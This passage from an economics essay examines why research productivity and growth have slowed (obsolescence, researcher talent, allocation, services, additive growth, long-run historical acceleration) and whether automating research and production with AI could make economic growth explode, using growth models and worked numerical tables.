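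The effect has doubled but is still small. A firm whose R&D grows by 4% a year would add about 0.04 percentage points to its annual TFP growth at the earlier elasticity and 0.08 at the later one. The rest of its productivity growth has to come from elsewhere, including other firms' ideas, so we can infer little about growth in the whole economy from this finding alone.

Ando and colleagues also ask why firms would keep expanding research if its productivity were falling by 8–10% a year. Firms can profit from spending more on research in a growing market, even when each improvement takes more work, because a 1% cost saving is worth ten times as much to a firm ten times the size.

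Ando and colleagues attribute the missing growth to research losing its commercial value faster. Assuming that research loses 15% of its value each year, they estimate that the gross return to R&D, meaning the extra yearly revenue from one more dollar of accumulated research, rose from 8.8% in the first period to 23.5% in the last. Firms should invest until this return just covers interest and the loss of value. Lower interest rates and more generous tax treatment should have reduced the return, so they conclude that the loss of value must have accelerated. They also find that firms tend to cut their own R&D when rivals raise theirs, and that this response has grown stronger. From it they estimate that research lost at least 12% of its value each year in 1977–91 and 32% in 2008–18, with wide margins of error.

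When research becomes obsolete faster, the same spending maintains a smaller stock of useful research. If R&D spending grows by 4% a year, the stock settles at about 6.3 years' worth of spending when 12% of it becomes obsolete annually (1 ÷ (0.04 + 0.12)), and at 2.8 years' worth when 32% does. In a later version of the paper, Ando and colleagues argue that this slower accumulation reduces R&D's contribution to productivity growth.

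They suggest that the net return, after subtracting the loss of value, may not have risen at all. But on their figures, if annual obsolescence rose from 10% in the first period to 30% in the last, the gross return rose from 6.4% to 48.3%, so the net return rose substantially. The estimates are too sensitive to the assumed rate of obsolescence to settle how profitable research has become.

An idea can also become worthless to the firm that had it without any loss to the economy. Nokia gave up developing its low-end smartphones when Apple and Google offered better ones, and buyers benefited. Such rivalry slows progress only to the extent that it diverts firms' effort from larger improvements to taking customers from each other. Faster obsolescence could therefore plausibly slow growth, but it is hard to say by how much.

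### A larger and less selective research workforce

Research productivity could also have fallen because the average researcher has become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, find that the share of the American labour force in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most gifted people went into research first, later recruits lowered the average ability of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that this average fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

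Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. People who leave research for other graduate jobs earned less as researchers than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are below its average. The pay gap between high and low earners has also widened among both researchers and other graduates, which they take as a sign that both groups now include a wider range of ability. They attribute most of the decline to the expansion of college education, which enlarged the pool of possible researchers.

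A lower average of this kind slows growth only temporarily, because the average stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising. Easy ideas, by contrast, keep running out for as long as technology advances. The forecast for long-run growth therefore depends on how much of the slowdown is due to each.

A fall of 49% over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. Suppose λ is 1, the number of researchers grows by 3% a year and technology grows by a steady 1%. Without a correction for talent, β is 3 and the return to research, r, is one third. With the correction, effective research grows by only 1.8% a year, so β is 1.8 and r is 0.56. If the labour force grows by 1% a year, technology can then grow by 0.56% a year in the long run instead of 0.33%. Ekerdt and Wu find a larger effect. In their estimate, the correction makes long-run growth 1.85 times as high, a gain of about half a percentage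 point in a simple version of the model.

Bloom and colleagues had allowed for part of this. When they added one percentage point a year to wage growth to adjust for less selective colleges, β fell from 3.4 to 2.5. That correction is about the size Ekerdt and Wu propose, but it implies long-run growth only 1.4 times as high. A decline in talent also leaves most of the fall in research productivity unexplained. Research productivity fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, so if researchers' ability halved, a 4-fold fall would remain.

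Other evidence also suggests that researchers' average ability has fallen, but it is not conclusive. Ekerdt and Wu cite a study which found that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially when the government expanded enrolment. In an updated appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) report that scores on an American aptitude test fell from one generation to the next among scientists and engineers, but not among other workers. They also find that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They acknowledge that this difference could reflect less experience or a growing burden of knowledge instead of less ability.

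The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. Ekerdt and Wu can follow individual researchers between jobs only from the 1990s on, so they need a model to estimate ability in 1960. Pay also became more unequal for reasons unrelated to ability. If the model treats some of that inequality as a wider spread of talent, it may exaggerate the decline.

### Weaker competition and the shift to services

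An invention raises national productivity only if firms adopt it or if the firms that have it grow. Asterisk gives the example of seed companies breeding better varieties that farmers don't buy, perhaps because they haven't heard of them or find them risky. Yields would stagnate even though the research succeeded.

Allocative efficiency is how well an economy directs workers and customers to its most productive firms. Suppose one firm produces 100 units per worker and another 200, and each employs half the workforce. Average output per worker is 150. If the more productive firm gains one percentage point of the workforce each year, the average rises by 1 unit, or 0.67%, even if neither firm improves. If workers stop moving, growth falls by 0.67 percentage points, and if they move back at the same rate, it falls by 1.33 points.

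Asterisk cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues suggesting that the average US firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but that less productive firms gained market share. Business dynamism, the rate at which new firms enter and successful ones displace others, has also declined. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates compared several possible causes, including taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm. They attributed nearly all of the decline to lagging firms catching up with leaders less often. Nobody has established why, though Asterisk suggests market power, regulation and poorer choices by investors as possible reasons. Ando and colleagues found that R&D had about twice as large an effect on productivity at the largest firm in each industry as elsewhere, and almost none at firms with fewer than 100 workers, which is consistent with leaders being entrenched.

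Asterisk also argues that markets now reward invention less, because the average patent's stock-market value has fallen. But if firms get 1.5 times as many patents from each research dollar and each patent is worth a third less, a dollar of research earns as much as before.

Worsening allocation explains a slow decade better than a slow half-century. If an economy is always equally bad at moving workers to its best firms, its productivity is lower but need not grow more slowly. Allocation would have to keep getting worse for fifty years to hold growth down that long. The timing also fits poorly, because Akcigit and Ates concentrate on the years since 1980, while TFP growth slowed around 1970 and research productivity was already falling before then. But poorer allocation may well have contributed to the second slowdown, after 2004.

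The economist Dietrich Vollrath argues in *Fully Grown* (2020) that slower growth is largely a result of success. American income per person grew by about 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century and by about 1% a year from 2000 to 2016. He attributes roughly 0.8 percentage points of that fall to slower growth in the quantity and skill of labour per person, as families became smaller, the population aged and schooling levelled off. He attributes another 0.2 points to the shift of spending towards services, and most of the rest to workers moving less often between firms and places.

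Services slow growth because many of them depend on a person's time, which is hard to reduce. As goods become cheaper, people spend more of their income on health care, education and restaurants. If productivity grows by 2% a year in goods and 0.5% in services, and spending is divided equally between them, overall growth is 1.25%. When services reach three quarters of spending, growth falls to 0.88%, although neither sector has slowed. In weak-link models, which extend this reasoning, the slowest-improving tasks limit total output.

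In this example, growth per researcher falls even if research works as well as ever in each sector. The shift to services cannot be the whole explanation, because Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity within single crops and in computer chips. The shift is also a minor part of the slowdown, going by Vollrath's figure of 0.2 points.

### Percentages or amounts?

All the evidence for a slowdown so far uses percentage growth. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, finds that TFP in the United States and many other countries has risen by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If so, the percentage rate falls simply because the base keeps getting larger.

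Corn yields are a simple example. Since the mid-twentieth century, American farmers have raised them by a roughly constant amount each year, about 1.5 to 2 bushels per acre. The table uses the lower figure.

| Yield, bushels per acre | Gain in the next year | Percentage growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 150 | 1.5 | 1.0% |

Progress is perfectly steady when measured in bushels but has slowed by more than half in percentage terms, and both descriptions are accurate. In a brief comment on the paper by Bloom and colleagues, Equitable Growth accepts that each innovation now matters less to people's wellbeing because they are so much richer, but asks why that should surprise anyone.

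The slowdown is smaller, but still there, when growth is measured in amounts rather than percentages. The next table applies Robert Gordon's averages, not the data Philippon used, to an index of American TFP that starts at 100 in 1920.

| Period | Growth, % a year | Points added to the index each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1920–1970 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
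| 2004–2014 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Growth after 1970 was about two thirds lower than before in percentage terms, but about 40% lower in absolute amounts. The revival of 1994–2004 also looks better in absolute amounts, matching the yearly gains of the mid-century boom.

Research productivity still falls on the additive measure. Research on corn seeds and crop protection rose 5.3-fold between 1969 and 2009. If yields rose by the same number of bushels every year, the bushels added per unit of research fell 5.3-fold, compared with a 12-fold fall when Bloom and colleagues measure yield growth in percentages. For the whole economy, technology roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so their 41-fold fall becomes about 14-fold.

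Linear growth is compatible with growth theory. In the idea production function, a constant number of researchers adds a constant amount of technology each year if β is exactly 1. But the number of researchers has grown enormously, so if yearly gains have stayed constant, diminishing returns must be stronger, with β above 1.

Linear and exponential growth are also hard to tell apart over a few decades. An index that grows by 1% a year for 40 years rises from 100 to 149. Halfway through, it stands at 122, while a straight line between the same endpoints would be at 124. Recessions and measurement errors can easily hide a 2% gap.

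Linear and exponential growth are easy to tell apart over centuries, and a single straight line does not fit. If technology now grows by 1% a year and has always grown by the same absolute amount, it was at zero a hundred years ago. Philippon therefore allows the line to become steeper occasionally, as he finds it did in the United States around 1930. Over a long period, a series of ever steeper lines looks much like an exponential curve, and the theory then has to explain why the line steepens.

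Philippon's model does give a different forecast between bends, with TFP growth taking a century to fall from 1% a year to 0.5%. Income per person would grow somewhat faster than TFP, because higher TFP also makes further investment worthwhile. In Solow's model, with a third of income going to capital, output per worker eventually rises by about 1.5% for each 1% rise in TFP. Incomes would therefore rise by a larger amount each year even as their percentage growth declined.

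### If the number of researchers were multiplied

Each explanation implies a different result from a much larger research effort. Suppose effort rose tenfold and stayed there, with λ at 1. If research productivity has fallen entirely because ideas are becoming harder to find, and β is 3, technology would eventually reach about 2.2 times the level it would otherwise have had (10^(1/3)), because most of the extra effort would go into overcoming the increasing difficulty.

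If declining talent caused part of the fall, the outlook is better for two reasons. First, the true β is lower. A tenfold increase in research effort eventually raises technology 2.5-fold if β is 2.5, but 3.6-fold if β is 1.8. Second, copies of one capable AI system would all be as able as the original, so adding them would not lower average talent. When the United States tripled the share of its workforce in research, the average ability of researchers halved on Ekerdt and Wu's estimate, so effective research per worker in the economy rose only about 1.5-fold. AI copies might still duplicate each other's work, perhaps more than people do, because they would think alike.

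If firms are holding growth back, extra researchers could do much less to raise it, depending on how firms do it. If firms always use half of all ideas, they would use ten times as many if there were ten times as many, and growth would rise as much as it would in a better market. But if farmers will try only one new seed variety every few years, or a hospital can reorganise only one department at a time, most of the extra ideas would go unused. Extra research would also add little if it mainly takes customers from rivals, since ten times as much of it could make products obsolete sooner without making them much better.

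## Did growth speed up in the past, and why did it stop speeding up?

World economic growth sped up over thousands of years, then stopped speeding up in the 1960s. A common explanation is that larger populations produced more ideas, which improved technology and let it feed more people, until families in richer countries began to have fewer children. If so, machines that could do research might speed growth up again, because an economy can build more machines regardless of the birth rate.

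### The long record

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, traces world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and reaches $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. Growth averaged about 0.05% a year before 1820 and 2.3% afterwards, so the doubling time fell from about 1,300 years to 30.

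Growth in world output slowed from nearly 6% in 1965 to an average of 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, which accounts for about one percentage point of the slowdown.

Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so output grew mainly because the population grew. The population estimates below come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993).

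| Year | World population, millions | Growth in the period that followed, % a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 |

The rise was uneven. Growth was slower around AD 1 than a thousand years earlier, and the Black Death reduced the population in the fourteenth century.

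### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration by combining two older ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that population grows to the maximum that technology and land can support. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had argued that a larger population has more potential inventors.

In Kremer's model the amount of land is fixed, so each additional person lowers income per head. When technology improves, income rises above subsistence and population grows until income falls back. If land earns a third of all income, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

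Each person also has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and everyone can use the invention. In the simplest version, doubling the population therefore makes technology grow twice as fast. Since population rises with technology, the population growth rate doubles too.

Suppose 100 million people improve technology by 0.02% a year, which makes the population grow by 0.06% a year. If that growth rate stayed constant, the population would double about every 1,160 years. In Kremer's model, the growth rate rises with population, so the first doubling takes about 830 years, the second 420 and the third 210. All the doublings after the first take as long in total as the first, so the population would become infinite after about 1,670 years.

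In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population. They calculated, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

The model applies to groups of people who share ideas, which need not be countries. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich because it can use technology that others invented. To test the model, he compared population size with later population growth over 37 periods. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster, and differences in population size statistically accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. Most of that fit comes from the last two centuries, when population and its growth rate both became large.

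He also compared regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Regions with more land, and so more people at the start, progressed faster technologically. This is better evidence that population was the cause, but only a few regions were isolated for that long.

### Acceleration when ideas get harder to find

Growth in Kremer's model can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, because population rises faster than technology. If land's share is one third, a 26% improvement in technology is enough to double the population. The table shows how the growth rate of technology changes with each doubling, using the idea production function with λ = 1.

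| β | Research effort needed for the same growth | Potential inventors | Growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Unchanged | Doubled | Doubles |
| 1 | 1.26 times | Doubled | Rises by 59% |
| 2 | 1.59 times | Doubled | Rises by 26% |
| 3 | Doubled | Doubled | Unchanged |
| 4 | 2.52 times | Doubled | Falls by 21% |

Growth accelerates if the return to research, λ/β, is greater than land's share of income. Kremer used the historical population record and modern productivity growth to calculate a β of 0.6 and a λ of 1.2, which give a return of 2. Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3 for the modern American economy, which gives a return of about one third, on the borderline because land's share is also about one third.

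However, Kremer considered one third a generous estimate of land's share. If land's share is one tenth and capital grows along with output, doubling the population still raises the growth rate by about 60% when β is 3. Past acceleration is therefore compatible with the steep diminishing returns that economists measure today.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

If technology improves by 1% a year and land's share of income is one third, population has to grow by 3% a year to keep income per person at subsistence. World population has never grown that fast. Even its peak growth rate of 2.1% a year would have offset technological progress of only about 0.7% a year, so faster progress had to make people richer.

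As people grew richer, they eventually had fewer children. Kremer lists several reasons, including better education and higher wages, which increase the income parents give up when they spend time raising children. In his model, population growth first rises with income and then falls, so the acceleration ends without any shortage of food or resources. Better technology now mostly raises incomes instead of the number of potential inventors.

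Growth stopped accelerating because ideas were getting harder to find and progress no longer produced many more people to look for them. Falling birth rates alone cannot explain the change. American research effort grew faster than world population ever did, because a larger share of people went into research, but with β at 3 this could sustain technological growth of only about 1.4% a year.

### Separate growth modes

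Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods, or modes, of steady growth, each much faster than the last. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted several such models to estimates of world output over two million years. The model he prefers has three modes and allows gradual transitions between them.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Became dominant |
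| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This model misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for a single accelerating curve, though it also has more adjustable numbers.

Output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brought a similar speedup, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's model suggests that this change could come within the century.

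That forecast rests on only two past transitions, and growth since 2000 has not followed the model. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. Under the model, the doubling time should have kept falling towards 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year, but the next doubling took 19 years. Hanson also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. That version predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, but output actually rose 37-fold.

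### One accelerating curve

Roodman fitted a single curve on which growth tends to rise with the size of the economy, and added random shocks whose effects carry forward. In his model, a plague or an early invention can change the course of history for centuries. When he ran the model 10,000 times starting from 10,000 BC, actual world output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the results.

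Starting from output in 2019, the model predicts that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman doesn't take this prediction literally. He thinks the infinity shows that the model stops being accurate at some point, perhaps because people need time to adopt inventions. In another simulation, where he let growth deplete natural resources, output exploded and then collapsed.

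Roodman also tested whether the model could have predicted each stage of history from the data before it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of simulations, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier trend implied. The surprise was mild, since he puts the chance of a deviation that large at about one in ten. The four most recent data points, from 1990 onwards, were all unexpectedly low.

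The recent shortfall is easier to see in growth rates. In the version of Roodman's curve without random shocks, the growth rate is roughly 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047.

| Year | Growth on the curve | Actual growth of world output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | 2.2% | 5.9% |
| 1997 | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 2019 | 6.4% | 3.7% (average since 2000) |

Growth was far above the curve in the 1960s and has since fallen well below it. To match the curve, growth would have to exceed 8% a year by 2026.

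Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that this one may be only a pause. It has lasted barely half a century out of twelve thousand years. But Vinding measured it in doublings of output, and it spans three of the fifteen and a half doublings since 10,000 BC, which is substantial evidence against a model in which growth depends on the size of the economy.

### Are the ancient data good enough?

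Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that nobody knows enough about ancient growth to tell steady acceleration from a single jump around the industrial revolution. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traces Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures Kremer used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) calls the method behind another set of estimates "educated guess-work".

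A modest error in a single figure could produce the apparent acceleration before 1500. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees with this, though he disagrees with much of Garfinkel's argument. The table shows what happens if the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times Kremer's figure.

| Population in AD 1 | Growth from 10,000 BC to AD 1, % a year | Growth from AD 1 to 1500, % a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
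| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| 255 million | 0.042 | 0.034 |

Estimates of output do not provide an independent check. AI Impacts finds that growth rose roughly in line with the size of the economy in DeLong's (1998) historical series. But Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong calculated missing incomes from population growth, using a relation observed between about 1850 and 1950, so errors in the population figures carry over into his output estimates.

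Garfinkel also examined archaeological data and found that the best of it is weak evidence against steady acceleration. He suspects that Kremer's model overstates how much invention contributed to growth before modern times. Farmers could also feed more people by clearing land, for example. He adds that the model may no longer predict acceleration if one of its key parameters is estimated from newer data, as a β of 3 illustrates.

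Christiano replies that throwing out bad data leaves the question open and is not evidence for a jump. He considers continuous acceleration the simpler hypothesis, because a series of separate growth modes needs more adjustable numbers. He also points out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. This point is weaker than it looks, because a single transition lasting three or four centuries would also produce rising growth after 1500.

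Garfinkel's objection weakens precise forecasts more than it weakens the case that faster growth is possible. Holden Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that growth has undisputedly been far faster since the industrial revolution than before it. If that came from a new growth mode, there could be another. Davidson likewise argues in a report for Coefficient Giving that people who distrust every model of long-run growth should still give some probability to explosive growth, because growth has risen greatly before. But we can't infer much about how large that probability should be from one well-documented acceleration.

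### 150 years at 2%

The best historical argument against a growth explosion comes from the last 150 years, during which American income per person has grown by about 2% a year. Jones points out that growth stayed near this rate as electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones arrived. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet long-run growth has not risen.

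One explanation is that these inventions kept growth from slowing. They gave researchers better instruments and new fields to explore, which helped to offset diminishing returns, as did longer schooling and the rising share of people in research. AI might then be the latest such invention, maintaining 2% growth for a while longer. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible.

If better tools have been offsetting diminishing returns, the usual estimates understate how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, and AI would have a steeper decline to offset. For example, if better instruments made the average researcher 1% more effective each year, American research productivity would have fallen by about 6.3% a year without them instead of 5.3%, and β would be about 4.0 instead of 3.4.

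American growth looks steady partly because the record starts around 1870, after much of the acceleration had already happened. Kremer notes that growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. Growth has also varied widely around its long-run average. American TFP grew about three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as in the following quarter-century, which suggests that electricity and related inventions raised growth for decades, but not permanently.

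The main reply to Jones's argument is that none of these technologies replaced researchers. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but as Jones observes, people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He also accepts that there is a case that automating intelligence would have broader effects than electricity or semiconductors did.

In Kremer's model, higher output in a farming economy supported more people and therefore more inventors. Electricity and computers also raised output, but richer societies did not use it to have more children, and the share of people in research cannot rise forever. If machines could do all of a researcher's work, an economy could again use higher output to increase its research effort, this time by building more machines.

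This reply applies only if AI can take over a researcher's whole job. Over the last 150 years, machines have often done part of a researcher's work, and none of them permanently raised American growth above 2%. That is good evidence that AI that only assists researchers won't cause explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about AI that replaces them, because no earlier machine has done so.

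## Would automated research overcome diminishing returns?

Growth would probably not explode if machines did all research while production still needed people, because diminishing returns in the economy as a whole look too steep. If machines also did all production work, growth would keep accelerating at any finite β until some other input ran short. A 2026 model by Tom Davidson and three co-authors adds AI's effect on its own software and chips. In that model, automating 13% of tasks is enough to make growth explode, provided that the tasks left to people don't hold back the rest.

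### The loop from output to research

In Jones's theory, growth slows because the number of human researchers cannot keep growing fast. The number of research machines can grow for as long as someone pays for them. Better technology raises output, and part of the extra output buys more research machines, which improve technology further. Growth speeds up if each round adds more research than is needed to offset ideas becoming harder to find.

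Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give this loop as one of three reasons why AI might speed up growth about tenfold. The others are that an AI workforce could expand quickly, and that automating many tasks quickly would itself bring a burst of output. The loop gives the economy increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling both workers and machines more than doubles output, because the extra workers also find new ideas.

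The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled several versions of the loop in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago, and they distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

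### Machines do the research, people still work in production

Suppose that output Q depends on technology A, capital K and labour L in the usual way:

Q = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

A is TFP and α is capital's share of income, about one third. The number of workers is constant. People invest a constant share of output, so in the long run capital grows as fast as output. Replacing K with Q on the right-hand side and solving gives

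Q ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With α at one third, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises both output and capital by 1.5%. If a constant share of all machines does research, research effort R also rises by 1.5%. Putting this into the growth equation g = δ·R^λ·A^(−β) gives

g ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if

λ/(1−α) > β

Trammell and Korinek derive this condition in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of the field. When λ is 1 and α is one third, the left-hand side is 1.5.

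| β | Growth rate after technology doubles |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 (computer chips) | 2.5 times as high |
| 1 | 1.4 times as high |
| 1.5 | Unchanged |
| 3 (whole economy) | 65% lower |

Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3 for the whole economy. At that value, automated research does not overcome diminishing returns, because each 1% improvement in technology allows 1.5% more research, and keeping growth steady would take 3% more. This feedback still slows the decline, so growth of 1.3% a year would halve in about 51 years, rather than about 26 with constant research effort.

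If the whole economy had the β of computer chips, growth would double from 1.3% to 2.6% in about 30 years and again in another 15, and the model would reach a singularity after about 59 years. These estimates assume that capital always keeps pace with output. Capital would lag behind in a growth explosion, but Aghion and colleagues prove for a closely related model that the lag only delays the singularity.

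Dividing both sides of the condition by β shows that growth accelerates if the return to research, r = λ/β, is greater than labour's share of income, which is two thirds. The standard estimate of r is one third. According to Trammell and Korinek, Ekerdt and Wu's correction for the declining talent of researchers raises it to about 0.6, which is still slightly too low. The migration studies that Jones cites give values from 0.7 to 1.3, which would put the economy near or above the threshold, though he suspects that they are too high for a whole country. The standard estimate therefore implies that growth would not accelerate, but the gap is small enough that better data could reverse this result.

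In some models, A multiplies only labour instead of the whole of output. This lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 1, but the same progress is then a larger percentage increase in A, which lowers a β of 3 to 2. β is therefore twice the threshold in both cases.

Trammell and Korinek suggest that three features of AI could make r higher for machines than for people. Spending more on human research adds separate brains, which communicate slowly, while spending more on AI could produce one larger and better-connected system. A large system might also consider combinations of ideas too big for a human mind. And copies of one good model would avoid the decline in average talent that occurs as more researchers are hired. Nobody has measured any of these effects at the scale that matters here.

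### A large boost below the threshold

Automated research could raise growth a great deal even if the feedback loop is too weak to cause an explosion. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for the past six years.

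If total research effort doubled every ten months, technology could grow by roughly 30% a year with r at one third. This could not last long, because Americans spend just under 2% of GDP on information-processing equipment. At that pace, the spending would grow about fifty-fold and absorb the whole economy in less than five years. A fifty-fold rise in research effort would eventually raise technology about 3.7-fold, the same as a century of growth at 1.3% a year. Falling chip prices would allow a larger rise, while limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once would delay the gain.

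After the boost, long-run growth would again depend on population. Trammell and Korinek calculate that technology would then grow at half the rate of population growth instead of a third, and the figure is two thirds if A is measured as TFP. If population grew by 1% a year, technology would grow by 0.5% to 0.7% a year. With a constant population, growth would still fall towards zero. But a boost of this size might also produce machines that can do the rest of the economy's work, in which case the long run would be very different.

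### Would firms pay for ever faster research?

The derivation assumes that people always invest the same share of output in research, whatever the return. But if innovation speeds up, rivals overtake each new product sooner, and at some point research stops being profitable. Trammell and Korinek point out that many models of this process, called creative destruction, already treat capital as the only input to research and still predict no explosion. In one model of creative destruction, in the appendix to Aghion and colleagues' work, AI can even reduce growth. It speeds up one stage of innovation but not another that needs people, and firms invest less in the human stage because rivals overtake them sooner.

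How much this matters depends on how AI changes the cost of innovation. Suppose a product costs $10 million to develop and earns $5 million a year while it leads the market, so the firm needs a two-year lead to break even. If AI halves the lead to one year and leaves the cost unchanged, the firm loses money. If AI also cuts the cost to $1 million, a lead of ten or eleven weeks is enough. Creative destruction therefore discourages innovation more where most of the cost lies outside research, such as in factories or clinical trials. Governments could also fund research that firms would not.

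### Machines take over production as well

Automating production strengthens the loop because capital grows with output but labour does not. The share of production that machines do enters the condition through α. The table assumes that machines do all research and that λ is 1.

| Share of production tasks done by machines (α) | Growth accelerates if β is below |
| --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 |
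| 2/3 | 3 |
| 9/10 | 10 |
| All | No limit |

With β at 3, the economy crosses the threshold when machines do more than two thirds of the work in production. If machines do only part of the research, the left-hand side shrinks in proportion. An economy that automates research and production equally needs to automate three quarters of each to reach the threshold.

One of the more surprising results of Aghion and colleagues is that explosive growth is possible without complete automation. Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the published proof, and the result still holds. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, has since posted a shorter proof that he obtained from the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

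The answer depends, however, on how the tasks combine. The table uses a Cobb–Douglas function, in which each task keeps the same share of total spending however cheap the others become. Plentiful machine work can then always make up for scarce human work. If tasks are instead weak links, the few left to people limit output. Aghion and colleagues find that growth in that case explodes only when machines can do every task.

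They also consider research that approaches full automation without reaching it. Suppose that research tasks are weak links with an elasticity of substitution of one half, and that each year machines take over 1% of the tasks that people still do. A constant number of researchers then concentrates on ever fewer tasks, and effective research grows by 2% a year. With a β of 1, technology also grows by 2% a year, indefinitely and without population growth. But the number of machines has to grow faster than effective research, which in an economy like the one above again requires β to be below 1.5. At a β of 3, machines would become the scarce input unless research equipment got cheaper much faster than other capital.

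**Complete automation.** When machines can do every task in production, output is simply

Q = A·K

and A is the value a machine produces in a year relative to its own cost. Even with no technological progress, machines can build more machines and output grows exponentially. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of machines wears out each year, capital grows at the rate s·A − d. Better technology raises A and therefore the growth rate itself.

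This is why the size of β no longer decides whether growth accelerates. Research effort grows as fast as the capital stock, and steady growth in effort sustains progress at any finite β. That progress then makes capital grow even faster. In the table below, people invest 20% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and each machine at first produces output worth half its cost per year.

| A | Growth of capital, % a year | Technological growth if β is 3, % a year | Years until A doubles, β = 3 | Years until A doubles, β = 10 |
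| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.7 | 24 | 81 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 9 | 31 |
| 2 | 35 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 75 | 25 | 2 | 7 |

This calculation assumes that technology grows r times as fast as capital, with λ set to 1. In an accelerating economy, technology would lag somewhat behind that pace, so the explosion would take longer than calculated. Steeper diminishing returns postpone the explosion by decades but do not prevent it.

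Growth would also accelerate if something kept technology improving at a constant rate. At 1% a year, A would double from 0.5 to 1 in 70 years, and output growth would rise from about 6% to 16%. This is a fairly slow Type I explosion.

Trammell and Korinek conclude from such models that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while the effect of automating research alone is ambiguous. Many discussions of AI put more emphasis on automating research. Trammell and Korinek add that full automation may come eventually even without rapid progress in AI. If a robot can replace a worker at any price, rising wages will eventually make the robot worth buying. With wages growing by 2% a year, a robot that is ten times too expensive today would become worth buying in about 116 years.

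Machines need energy, minerals and land, which could run short. These resources currently account for less than 5% of income, and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Suppose that natural resources keep a share of exactly 5% and machines do everything else. Growth then accelerates if λ/0.05 > β, so with λ = 1 it accelerates for any β below 20.

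Resource owners' share of income could rise, though, if output grew much faster than the supply of resources and nothing could replace them. Trammell and Korinek show that growth would start to slow once the share was high enough to reverse the inequality. With β at 3 and λ at 1, this happens when the share reaches a third, roughly seven times its present level, and output could grow enormously before then.

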